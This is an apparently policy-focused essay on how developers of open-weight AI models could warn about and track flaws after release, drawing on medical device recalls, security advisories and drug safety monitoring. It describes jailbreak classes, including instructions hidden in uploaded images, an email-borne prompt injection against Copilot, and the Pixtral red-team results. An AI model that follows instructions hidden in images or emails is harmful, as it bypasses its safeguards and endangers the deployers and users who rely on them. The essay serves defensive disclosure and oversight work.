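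Under Meta's licences for its Llama models, a user whose agreement is terminated for a breach must stop using the model and delete it. A developer could write a similar clause for safety, requiring holders to stop using a named version within, say, 30 days of a published recall notice. This would give willing companies a clear instruction and a legal reason to follow it. It would not deter people who misuse the model, because they are already breaking the law or the licence, and it would come too late for models already released on permissive terms. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers WizardLM-2 and gpt-oss-120b, grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so anyone who keeps to its conditions may go on using and sharing those weights even if the developer asks for them back.

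## The case for warnings and fixes, on the model of field safety notices

A developer that cannot retrieve its released weights can still warn users about their flaws. The second of the five views holds that the normal way to deal with a hazard is to warn users and correct the product where it is. Medical device manufacturers often do this when the fault is in software. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, a review of US records, found that 428 of 523 software recalls between 2002 and 2010 mentioned a software upgrade.

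A warning can protect people even when no fix exists. If a shop learns that text in a customer's photograph can jailbreak its assistant, it can turn off photo uploads the same afternoon or cut the assistant's access to order records, without new weights or the developer's permission. The developer can publish a warning without a customer list or legal control over copies of the model.

Companies also lose little by issuing a warning, which affects how soon they admit to a problem. A company that must either pull a popular product or stay silent has a reason to doubt early reports of a fault. If it can publish a two-page notice instead, it has less to lose by taking those reports seriously.

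### How a field safety notice works

EU device law uses the term "field safety corrective action" for anything a manufacturer does to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. Examples in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) include returning or destroying the device, modifying it, inspecting it more often, and changing its software. A software change can mean going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Advice alone also counts. When doctors cannot justify removing an implant, the action may be only to follow patients more closely.

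Suppose a manufacturer finds that its infusion pumps sometimes miscalculate a dose. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires it to tell the national authorities about the corrective action before starting it, unless the action is too urgent to wait. The manufacturer must also report any serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. If it is unsure whether an incident qualifies, it must still report it.

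The manufacturer then drafts the field safety notice and, except in urgent cases, sends the draft to the authority for comment. The authority has two weekdays to comment under the revised guidance, according to QbD Group's summary, *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the notice must at least identify the device and the manufacturer, explain the malfunction and its risks "without understating the level of risk", and state every action users should take.

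The European Commission's template, *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018), is more detailed, with spaces for the probability of the problem, the deadline for acting and the risk that will remain after users have followed the advice. It also includes a request for recipients to forward the notice to any organisation that has since received the device. The template is optional, but the Commission strongly encourages manufacturers to use it in its guidance, according to MedTech Europe's *New template for Field Safety Notice is published at the Commission website* (2018).

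Customers confirm receipt on a reply form. The version from Infarmed, the Portuguese regulator, *Minimal Contents for Receipt Confirmation*, includes a contact's name and job and serves as proof that the customer received and understood the notice. Distributors fill in a different form. On the one published by Swissmedic (2023), the Swiss regulator, they confirm that they informed the customers they had identified and that all of them replied, and they state how many devices they returned or destroyed. The manufacturer can therefore see where in the supply chain the notice stopped and follow up with whoever has not answered.

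The field safety notice system is cluttered with duplicates and updates. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, collected 956 notices from the websites of regulators in 20 countries. Only 121 remained for analysis after they removed duplicates, and 50 of the 124 entries they coded were updates to earlier notices. They conclude that clinicians struggle to keep track, partly because they have to search each national site separately. Popular open-weight models have far more derivatives than a pacemaker has versions, so if every derivative had its own notice, users could easily miss the important notices.

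### The 2017 pacemaker correction

In August 2017 the FDA announced a correction for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, because an attacker near a patient could have sent commands to the device to drain its battery or pace the heart wrongly. Abbott had acquired the six affected models when it bought St. Jude Medical that January (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). The FDA notice, reprinted in iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, describes the firmware update as a recall, "specifically a corrective action".

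Clinic staff corrected the pacemaker without removing it. They held a wand over the device and loaded new firmware, its built-in software. This took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Fortune (2017) reported that the FDA recommended against removing the devices.

Uptake was modest. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators in 24 months, and estimates that 25% of active devices had the new firmware by September 2019. That would leave around 1.2 million devices without it. These figures combine both types of device across many countries, so they don't give a separate rate for the 465,000 American pacemakers. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit.

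Some of the doctors who did not update their patients' pacemakers may have had good reasons. Abbott counted complications in 0.032% of updates, or about 130 cases, and around 16 patients needed further surgery. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. A doctor whose patient depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat could reasonably have left the old firmware in place. Deployers of an AI model face a similar but milder choice, since a corrected model may refuse more harmless requests.

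Conditions strongly favoured the correction, since the patients had doctors, the doctors had the equipment, and the repair was quick. Yet only about a quarter of devices had it after two years, so a developer of open-weight models should not expect most holders to replace a flawed version soon after a notice. Even so, the correction gave some 400,000 people better protection, nearly all of them without further surgery.

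In April 2018 the FDA also announced an update for Abbott's defibrillators. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* notes that doctors could disable radio communication on devices that couldn't accept the update. This removed a convenient function but closed the route of attack. Turning off image input on a vision-language model does much the same, and leaves a working text model.

### Security advisories and why jailbreaks fit them badly

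Software developers have long issued warnings without knowing who their users are. Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the developer, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away, to give the developer time to prepare a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. The developer then publishes a security advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Most such flaws also get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way.

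The closest precedent for open weights is Log4j, a free component for recording what a program does, which developers had built into a vast number of other products. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over machines running it. Apache could not have listed the users, but the vulnerability record, CVE-2021-44228, identified the affected versions, so companies could scan their systems for them and install a newer one. The first fix was incomplete, and Apache released further versions within days.

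Scanning worked because the flaw was in particular lines of code, which a given version either contained or did not. A jailbreak class cannot be traced to particular lines because the model's tendency to comply depends on billions of parameters at once, so the practical way to find out whether a model has the weakness is to attack it. Listing the affected versions is just as hard. A fine-tuned derivative may have inherited the weakness or made it worse, and if an optimised image transfers between models, one record may have to cover several developers' products.

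It is also unclear when a developer can call a jailbreak class fixed. A patched version of Log4j rejects the malicious input every time, whereas a retrained model may only comply less often. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cutting an attack's success rate from 90% to 5% is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try 50 times still has a 92% chance of getting through. The true figure may be lower because real attempts are not fully independent. Even so, an advisory that read only "fixed in version 2" would mislead its readers.

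Severity is also hard to score because it depends on how the model is used. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a language-model system, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. They point out that the same input may be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know which of these its users have built.

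Security organisations have nevertheless started to record such flaws. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a numbered note on two jailbreaks that worked on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let attackers obtain private data by hiding instructions in an email. The Copilot flaw fits the CVE system much better because it affected one product and Microsoft could repair it on its own servers.

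A numbered record could be useful even if nobody can repair the existing copies. Because an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues infer that any changes DeepSeek made to its safeguards did not address it. If that jailbreak had a number, customers could ask whether DeepSeek had tested the new model against it.

### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed adapting the security system to AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). They prefer the word "flaw" because many failures of AI models, such as biased answers, are not security vulnerabilities. Under their proposal, developers would publish extended model cards that set out what the model is for and how it should behave. A finder could then demonstrate a flaw by showing that the model departs from its card. An independent panel would settle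 disputes, and automated checks would help verify reports.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial of this idea at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2024. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid the people who submitted them. The equivalent for a medical device is a correction to the instructions for use. A developer can correct the documentation of any open-weight model, but people who already have the model will see the change only if they look for it.

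*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) drafts a standard form for flaw reports and asks developers to run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also proposes shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. This last proposal matters most for jailbreak classes that transfer between models, since a researcher who tells one developer has no easy way to warn the others.

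Adoption has been piecemeal, and the shared reporting channel that Longpre and colleagues wanted does not appear to have become standard practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against some of their hosted models, but OpenAI's programme required participants to keep their findings confidential, so developers of other models with the same weakness could not use them. In August 2025 OpenAI also ran a contest, with $500,000 in prizes, for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. It promised to publish tests based on the confirmed findings for other developers to use.

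### Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers model weights

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, comes closest to imposing a legal duty to send such warnings. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other obligations will follow on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting rules cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, TechInformed reports. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* is a practical guide to these deadlines. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them what they can do, much as a field safety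 notice does.

It is uncertain whether published weights count as a product under the Act. The Act defines software as computer code, and a weights file consists of numbers that other code processes. The Act also requires a product to have a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, and a weights file has none until somebody loads it into a program. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, contrasts this requirement with the AI Act, which covers models whether or not they are connected.

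Giving a model away does not automatically exempt its developer from the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's definition of a manufacturer, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, includes those who market a product under their own name for free. But the European Commission says the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may well meet that test, while a university that publishes a research model probably does not.

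The legal position is clearer for a company that builds an open-weight model into a product and sells it, because the product is software that normally connects to a network and the company is its manufacturer. According to the law firm CMS, using an open-source model instead of a provider's commercial interface makes little legal difference. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, the Act covers software that runs on the user's side but not software that people only access remotely. A packaged assistant that runs an open-weight model on a shop's own computers is therefore more likely to fall under the Act than a chatbot on a website.

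Even where the Act applies, manufacturers may not have to report a new jailbreak class. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. Researchers who demonstrate a jailbreak are not malicious actors, and a misuser who jailbreaks a private copy owns the system. A customer who uses a doctored photograph to jailbreak a shop's assistant could meet the definition, but the manufacturer would have to learn of the incident before it could report it. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish details of vulnerabilities once they have released a security update, so they may never have to publish details of a jailbreak class that has no fix. Device law, by contrast, requires a notice even when the corrective action is only advice.

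### The Pixtral case

In May 2025 the American security company Enkrypt AI published the *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report*, its findings on Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, two vision-language models from the French developer Mistral. The company wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then converted each into an image-text pair. Human reviewers helped judge the models' answers, which were all text. On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and the rate for the weapons prompts was 90%.

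The typed part of each prompt looked harmless. In a press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) attributes the results to instructions hidden in the image files. A filter that checks only the typed text would miss them. This is the simplest class of multimodal jailbreak.

The report's most widely quoted figures, which compare Pixtral with other models, are its weakest. Pixtral's absolute failure rates are much better evidence of a problem. The report states that the Pixtral models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce content about child exploitation. For weapons, it gives the multiple as 40 in one place and 18 in another. These multiples depend heavily on a few answers from the comparison models. If Pixtral failed on 90% of the 200 weapons prompts, a multiple of 18 means the others failed on about ten, and a multiple of 40 means they failed on four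 or five.

Enkrypt tested hosted versions of the models, Pixtral Large through Amazon's Bedrock service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform, so it did not directly test the copies that people had downloaded. Bedrock labels its Pixtral Large 25.02, for February 2025, whereas the weights that Mistral published are numbered 2411, for November 2024. Someone who had downloaded Pixtral Large could not have told from the report whether it was exactly the model that Enkrypt tested, which a field safety notice would have had to make clear.

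Enkrypt also had a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells the kind of safeguards and monitoring that its report recommends. A company with a financial motive also publicised the pacemaker flaws. The Washington Times (2017) reports that Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, publicised vulnerabilities in St. Jude's devices in August 2016, and that St. Jude sued it for defamation. A year later the FDA was telling patients about a security update. A financial motive is a good reason to repeat a test independently rather than ignore it. Enkrypt also criticised a closed model, reporting in July 2025 that combined text and image attacks on weapons topics succeeded 52% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (Enkrypt AI, 2025).

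Mistral replied that it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", would examine the results in detail, and was partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, to test for such vulnerabilities. Thorn told Euronews that it was not currently working with Mistral on testing, though the two were in discussions, as Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, emphasised collaboration on safety measures, according to ITEdgeNews.

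Neither reply told people with copies of the models what to do. Mistral had released Pixtral 12B in September 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Pixtral Large two months later under a research licence. It does not appear to have withdrawn either model's weights after the report or published a repaired version. AWS and Mistral could add filters to the services they ran, but a company with its own copy of Pixtral 12B had to learn of the problem from the press and work out its own response.

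### The disclosure dilemma

A notice about a jailbreak class also reaches people who would like to use it, a risk that a notice about a failing battery doesn't carry. Coordinated disclosure normally handles this risk by keeping the flaw secret until a repair is ready. Users remain exposed in the meantime, but the repair justifies the wait. If no repair will ever reach the copies in circulation, secrecy leaves the people who hold them exposed without any benefit to them.

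Struppek and colleagues write that FAR.AI's policy is to disclose vulnerabilities to developers "when patchable" and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that companies, researchers and policymakers can act on the information. The policy is sensible, but a single flaw can be patchable in some deployments of a model and not in others. DeepSeek could block a jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own service within days and train its next model to resist it, but neither step would protect the copies of V4-Pro that people had already downloaded.

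The harm a notice does depends on who learns something useful from it. Misusers who have the weights learn little, because they can remove the safeguards altogether. Attackers without the weights gain the most, because they can now try the jailbreak on a shop's or clinic's assistant. Publication therefore helps deployers who read the notice and act on it, but puts those who miss it at greater risk.

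A brief private stage would reduce that drawback. The finder could first tell the developer, the large hosting companies and the makers of guard models, who are few enough to contact individually and can protect many users at once. After a few weeks, the developer or finder would publish a notice that names the class of vulnerability, the affected models and the available defences, but contains no working example. This favours customers of large hosts over small companies that run their own copies of the model, and the secret may leak. Those are good reasons to keep the private stage short, and to skip it if attackers are already sharing the jailbreak, as happened with DeepSeek.

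Withholding the working example helps more for some classes of attack than for others. An optimised image is hard to make, so withholding the finished file is useful. When the attack is text placed in a photograph, a one-sentence description may be enough for someone to reproduce it. Enkrypt's report handles disclosure badly because it prints a working attack prompt while blacking out parts of the models' answers.

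### What a notice for a vision-language model would say

The EU template for devices can serve as a starting point. An adapted notice for a vision-language model might contain the following:

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Addressees | Hosting companies, deployers that accept images from outsiders, and publishers of derivatives |
| Affected models | Names, hub addresses and file hashes of the versions tested, with separate lists of derivatives found vulnerable, found resistant and not yet tested |
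| Problem | The jailbreak class in plain words, for example "writing inside an uploaded image can bypass the model's refusals" |
| Hazard | The worst plausible result, stated separately for a model that only writes text and for one that can use files, accounts or other software |
| Probability | Success rates with and without the attack, the number of requests and attempts, the method of grading, and the access an attacker needs |
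| Action for deployers | Turn off image input or accept images only from trusted senders; screen image and text together; restrict what the model can do without human approval |
| Deadline | A date for each action, with the earliest for services open to the public |
| Action by the developer | The corrected version and its hash, or a plain statement that none is coming |
| Remaining risk | The success rate that testers still found after each recommended measure |
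| Reply and updates | A way to confirm receipt and report attacks, and the date of the next notice |
| Passing it on | A request that publishers of derivatives copy the notice onto their own model cards |

A developer could fill in most of the notice within days of confirming a jailbreak class. Estimating the remaining risk would take longer, because testers would have to repeat the attack against each defence, and the estimate could change as attackers adapt. The developer should publish the rest of the notice without waiting for that estimate. The EU system allows for this, since its template has a space for saying when a follow-up notice will appear.

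Notices for open-weight models would lack two safeguards of the device system. A device authority can object if a draft notice plays down the risk, but nobody has that job for model weights, so a developer could understate its own product's flaw. Outside researchers could partly fill the gap by publishing their own test results alongside the notice. The reply form would also be less useful, because a developer of open weights would know only who had replied, whereas a device manufacturer can compare the replies with its sales records and telephone the customers who have not answered.

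## The case for continuous monitoring, on the model of drug safety

A developer can send a safety notice about a flaw only after somebody has found it. The third of the five views is therefore about finding flaws, by pooling reports of harm for as long as people use a model.

Drug regulators collect such reports because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that these studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes even one case is:

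1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure. If doctors report only one case in 20, the regulator still receives about five reports. Each doctor saw one patient and had no reason to suspect a pattern, but five cases of a rare injury after the same drug justify an investigation.

Companies and regulators have often acted on evidence this thin. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals studied. The share was lower for drugs launched from 2000 onwards, at 9 of 26.

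Pooling reports could work the same way for an open-weight model. A clinic might notice that its assistant has put a stranger's details into the summary of a scanned letter, while a shop finds that its assistant has promised a customer an absurd refund. Each would probably put the mistake down to the usual unreliability of language models. Someone who had both reports, and 50 more like them, might notice that every case involved an image with pale writing in the margin. Pooling could therefore uncover an attack that nobody had thought of, whereas testers before release can try only the attacks they know or can devise. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after deployment.

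### How pharmacovigilance works

The process begins with a spontaneous report. A patient, nurse or doctor who suspects that a medicine has caused harm fills in a form giving the drug, dose, batch number, dates, reaction, outcome and any other medicines the patient was taking. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it also plans to use for devices, vaccines, food and other products.

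People describe the same injury in different words, so staff code each report with terms from a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. This way, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction. The FDA database also follows an international reporting format, which helps regulators and companies exchange reports.

Analysts next look for signals, which are drug-reaction pairs that appear more often than expected. A signal is only a reason to investigate. US law requires the FDA to screen its database and publish the potential signals it finds.

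Reviewers then assess whether the drug caused the reaction. They consider whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge), whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge), and whether another medicine could explain it. A scale from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala has categories from "certain" to "unlikely", plus two for reports that reviewers cannot yet classify or cannot assess. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* notes that reviewers most often use clinical judgement, alone or with such a scale, and that they use statistical methods and observational studies for whole populations.

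Manufacturers also have to review their drugs when no one has raised a safety concern. By default, the EU requires a safety report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Before approval, the company also submits a separate risk-management plan, which lists the known risks, the suspected ones and the gaps in the evidence, such as a lack of data on pregnant women. The plan also sets out how the company will study and reduce each risk.

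If a risk proves real, the mildest response is usually to change the label by adding a warning or listing patients who should not take the drug. Regulators can also restrict distribution or, as a last resort, withdraw the drug. The United States restricts isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Pharmacies may dispense it only under a programme that registers prescribers, pharmacies and patients and requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant.

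A developer of open weights could copy most of this process by accepting reports, classifying them, investigating them, publishing a periodic review and correcting the model card. Restricted distribution is the exception, because the isotretinoin programme works by controlling every new supply of the drug, and a person who has downloaded a model needs no further supply.

### Under-reporting and delay

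Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of the harms they see from drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even among 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away from the body, only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* gives an older estimate that people report 5% to 10% of reactions, but notes that the true extent is unknown and may differ between drugs.

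The number of reports can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* mentions media attention, changes in the law and the novelty of a drug. The same would probably happen with AI models. After the press covered Enkrypt's tests, for instance, a database might have received a burst of complaints about Pixtral and very few about a similar model that had received no coverage.

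Reports don't lead quickly to withdrawal either. For the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, with no consistent improvement since, and reactions discovered sooner after launch did not lead to faster action. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of the delay was reasonable, because a first report may be too weak to act on. But in three years, the developer of an open-weight model may have released several successors while people go on using old copies.

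Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody reads them. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) describes this problem in the FDA's database for medical devices. Between 2003 and 2007, the agency documented a review within 60 days for far fewer than half of the reports it received.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts often detect signals with the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a given problem with the share for all other products. To apply it to a vision-language model, an analyst would count four groups of reports:

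- a: reports that name the model and describe the problem
- b: reports that name the model and describe something else
- c: other reports that describe the problem
- d: other reports that describe something else

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Take an invented database with 4,200 reports about vision-language models. Two hundred of them name Model X, and 30 of those describe writing in an image that got past the model's refusals. Among the other 4,000 reports, 40 describe the same problem. The shares are 15% and 1%, so the PRR is 15. A 95% interval shows how far chance might have affected the result:

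exp[ln(PRR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d))]

It runs from about 9.6 to 23.6, which is strong evidence that people report this problem unusually often for Model X.

Now suppose that nine in ten people reporting on Model X don't know which model they used. Because they can't name it, their reports fall into the comparison group.

| | a | b | c | d | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
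| Every report names the model | 30 | 170 | 40 | 3,960 | 15 | 9.6 to 23.6 |
| Nine in ten Model X reports lose the name | 3 | 17 | 67 | 4,113 | 9.4 | 3.2 to 27 |

The PRR stays surprisingly high despite the missing names. Because names went missing equally often from both kinds of report, the problem still makes up 15% of the reports that name Model X. The PRR falls only because the 27 stray reports raise the problem's share of the comparison group from 1% to 1.6%. The missing names affect the count of reports much more. A widely used rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. Model X barely qualifies, with exactly three reports, and one more missing name would hide the signal.

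In practice, some kinds of reports may omit the model's name more often than others. A customer who sees a shop's assistant misbehave is unlikely to know which model it runs, whereas an engineer complaining about slow answers knows. Reports would also be split among derivatives of the same model. If the 30 reports named 15 derivatives, with two reports for each, none would reach the threshold of three. Drug databases deal with this by grouping brand names under their active ingredient. A database for AI models would have to group derivatives under the model they came from, which requires knowing which model that was.

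The PRR also does not detect flaws that many models share. If an optimised image works equally well on every model, the share of reports about that attack rises for all of them and the ratio stays close to 1. To find these flaws, analysts would also have to compare the reports with those from earlier months.

Even a perfect set of reports could not show how often the model causes harm. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

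Reports = uses × rate of harm × share of harms reported

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues acknowledge in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that adverse-event reports cannot convey the size of a risk without figures on use. Even if people reported every harm, 30 reports would mean a rate of 1% across 3,000 image uploads but 0.001% across three million. A company that hosts its model can count the uploads, but an open-weight developer has only download counts, which reveal little about use. The developer also does not know what share of harms people report.

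Missing labels are already a problem for medical devices. Holtzman and Redberg report that US insurance claims for prescription drugs include a standard code, but that claims and health records still don't consistently include the identifiers of implanted devices. Records may also name an AI-enabled device without indicating that it uses AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues, in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), found that most regulators' databases had no tag for AI, so they had to start from products they already knew and search for similar ones. Regulators had registered those products, but few open-weight models have been through any comparable process.

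### Existing channels for reporting AI incidents

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

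These deadlines put little pressure on a developer that cannot see how people use its model, because they run only from when the developer learns that the model was involved. The developer must also supply details, such as the inputs that led to the harm, only "to the best of their knowledge". The duty to look for incidents matters more. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report an incident. An open-weight developer can do all of this without access to anyone's copy of the model.

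The Code's closest equivalent to a periodic safety report is the Model Report, in which a developer justifies its view that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged. A file of weights does not change by itself, so an open-weight developer might be able to skip these updates. A new class of jailbreak should still trigger an update if it seriously undermines the original justification.

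The Code has a larger gap for withdrawn models. It defines post-market monitoring as ending when a model is no longer available on the market, so a developer that took its files down because of a dangerous flaw could stop monitoring while thousands of copies remained in use. The duty to report incidents covers the model's "entire lifecycle", but it is unclear whether that includes copies outside the developer's control.

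Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. A company that builds a medical triage tool on open weights is normally the system's provider, so the developer of the weights may never hear about an incident involving the tool.

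California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. According to the National Law Review, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a portal at the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

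The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak of a clinic's assistant would almost never qualify. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The statute does not separately require the model's name or version, although the description would presumably include it. According to CalMatters (2025), outsiders cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and the state will publish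 its first summary in 2027.

Public databases accept much weaker evidence. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which relies on news coverage. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. The developer doesn't have to contribute to either database, but can search both for its model's name. That helps only if the person who reported the incident or the journalist who covered it knew the name.

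| Channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm, a serious security breach or disruption of infrastructure | Search public sources and give users a way to report |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, and the public | A narrow set of extreme incidents | Report any that it discovers |
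| Public incident databases | Anyone, voluntarily | Any reported AI harm, or news coverage | Search for its models and add what it knows |

Pharmacovigilance finds hidden harms because it accepts reports with weak evidence and assigns trained staff to examine them. The legal duties for AI models mostly begin once the harm is severe and someone has linked it to a model. The public databases accept such reports, but no authority has to investigate them.

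### Proposals to adapt drug monitoring to AI

In 2021 Peter Embi, a medical informatics researcher, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues develop the idea into a set of practices. Patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers could file reports, which would include the system's version, the hardware, the software that prepared the data and the events before the error. Reports would use common terms so that analysts could combine them across hospitals. Each system would come with a document listing its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency.

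Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 existing reporting systems and recommend a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and companies further down the supply chain could report anything else. They also want legal protection for people who report promptly and honestly. They point to the US system for reporting aviation near misses, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. It shields pilots who report their own mistakes from some penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends adverse-event reporting, as a first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

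In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose that whoever runs a reporting system link certain patterns in the reports to specific actions. In one of their examples, the developer returns to an earlier version of the model and examines why its own tests missed the fault. That would suit a hosted model like GPT-4o but not open weights, for which the useful part of the proposal is committing to a response in advance. A developer could promise, for example, to publish a notice within a week once three independent deployers have reported the same attack.

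The program that runs an open-weight model could also solve part of the labelling problem automatically, because it has a record of which file it loaded. It could add the file's hash to a report, along with the model's settings and whether a guard model was switched on. The deployer would attach the image and describe what happened. Like a medicine's batch number, the hash would identify the exact version used, even if it was a derivative, though it wouldn't show which model the derivative came from.

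### Misuse that nobody reports

Most harm from medicines is unintended, and a patient with a rash usually wants the doctor to know. Good-faith deployers also have reason to report attacks on their assistants, although some may stay quiet for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. The EU has tried to reduce that fear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

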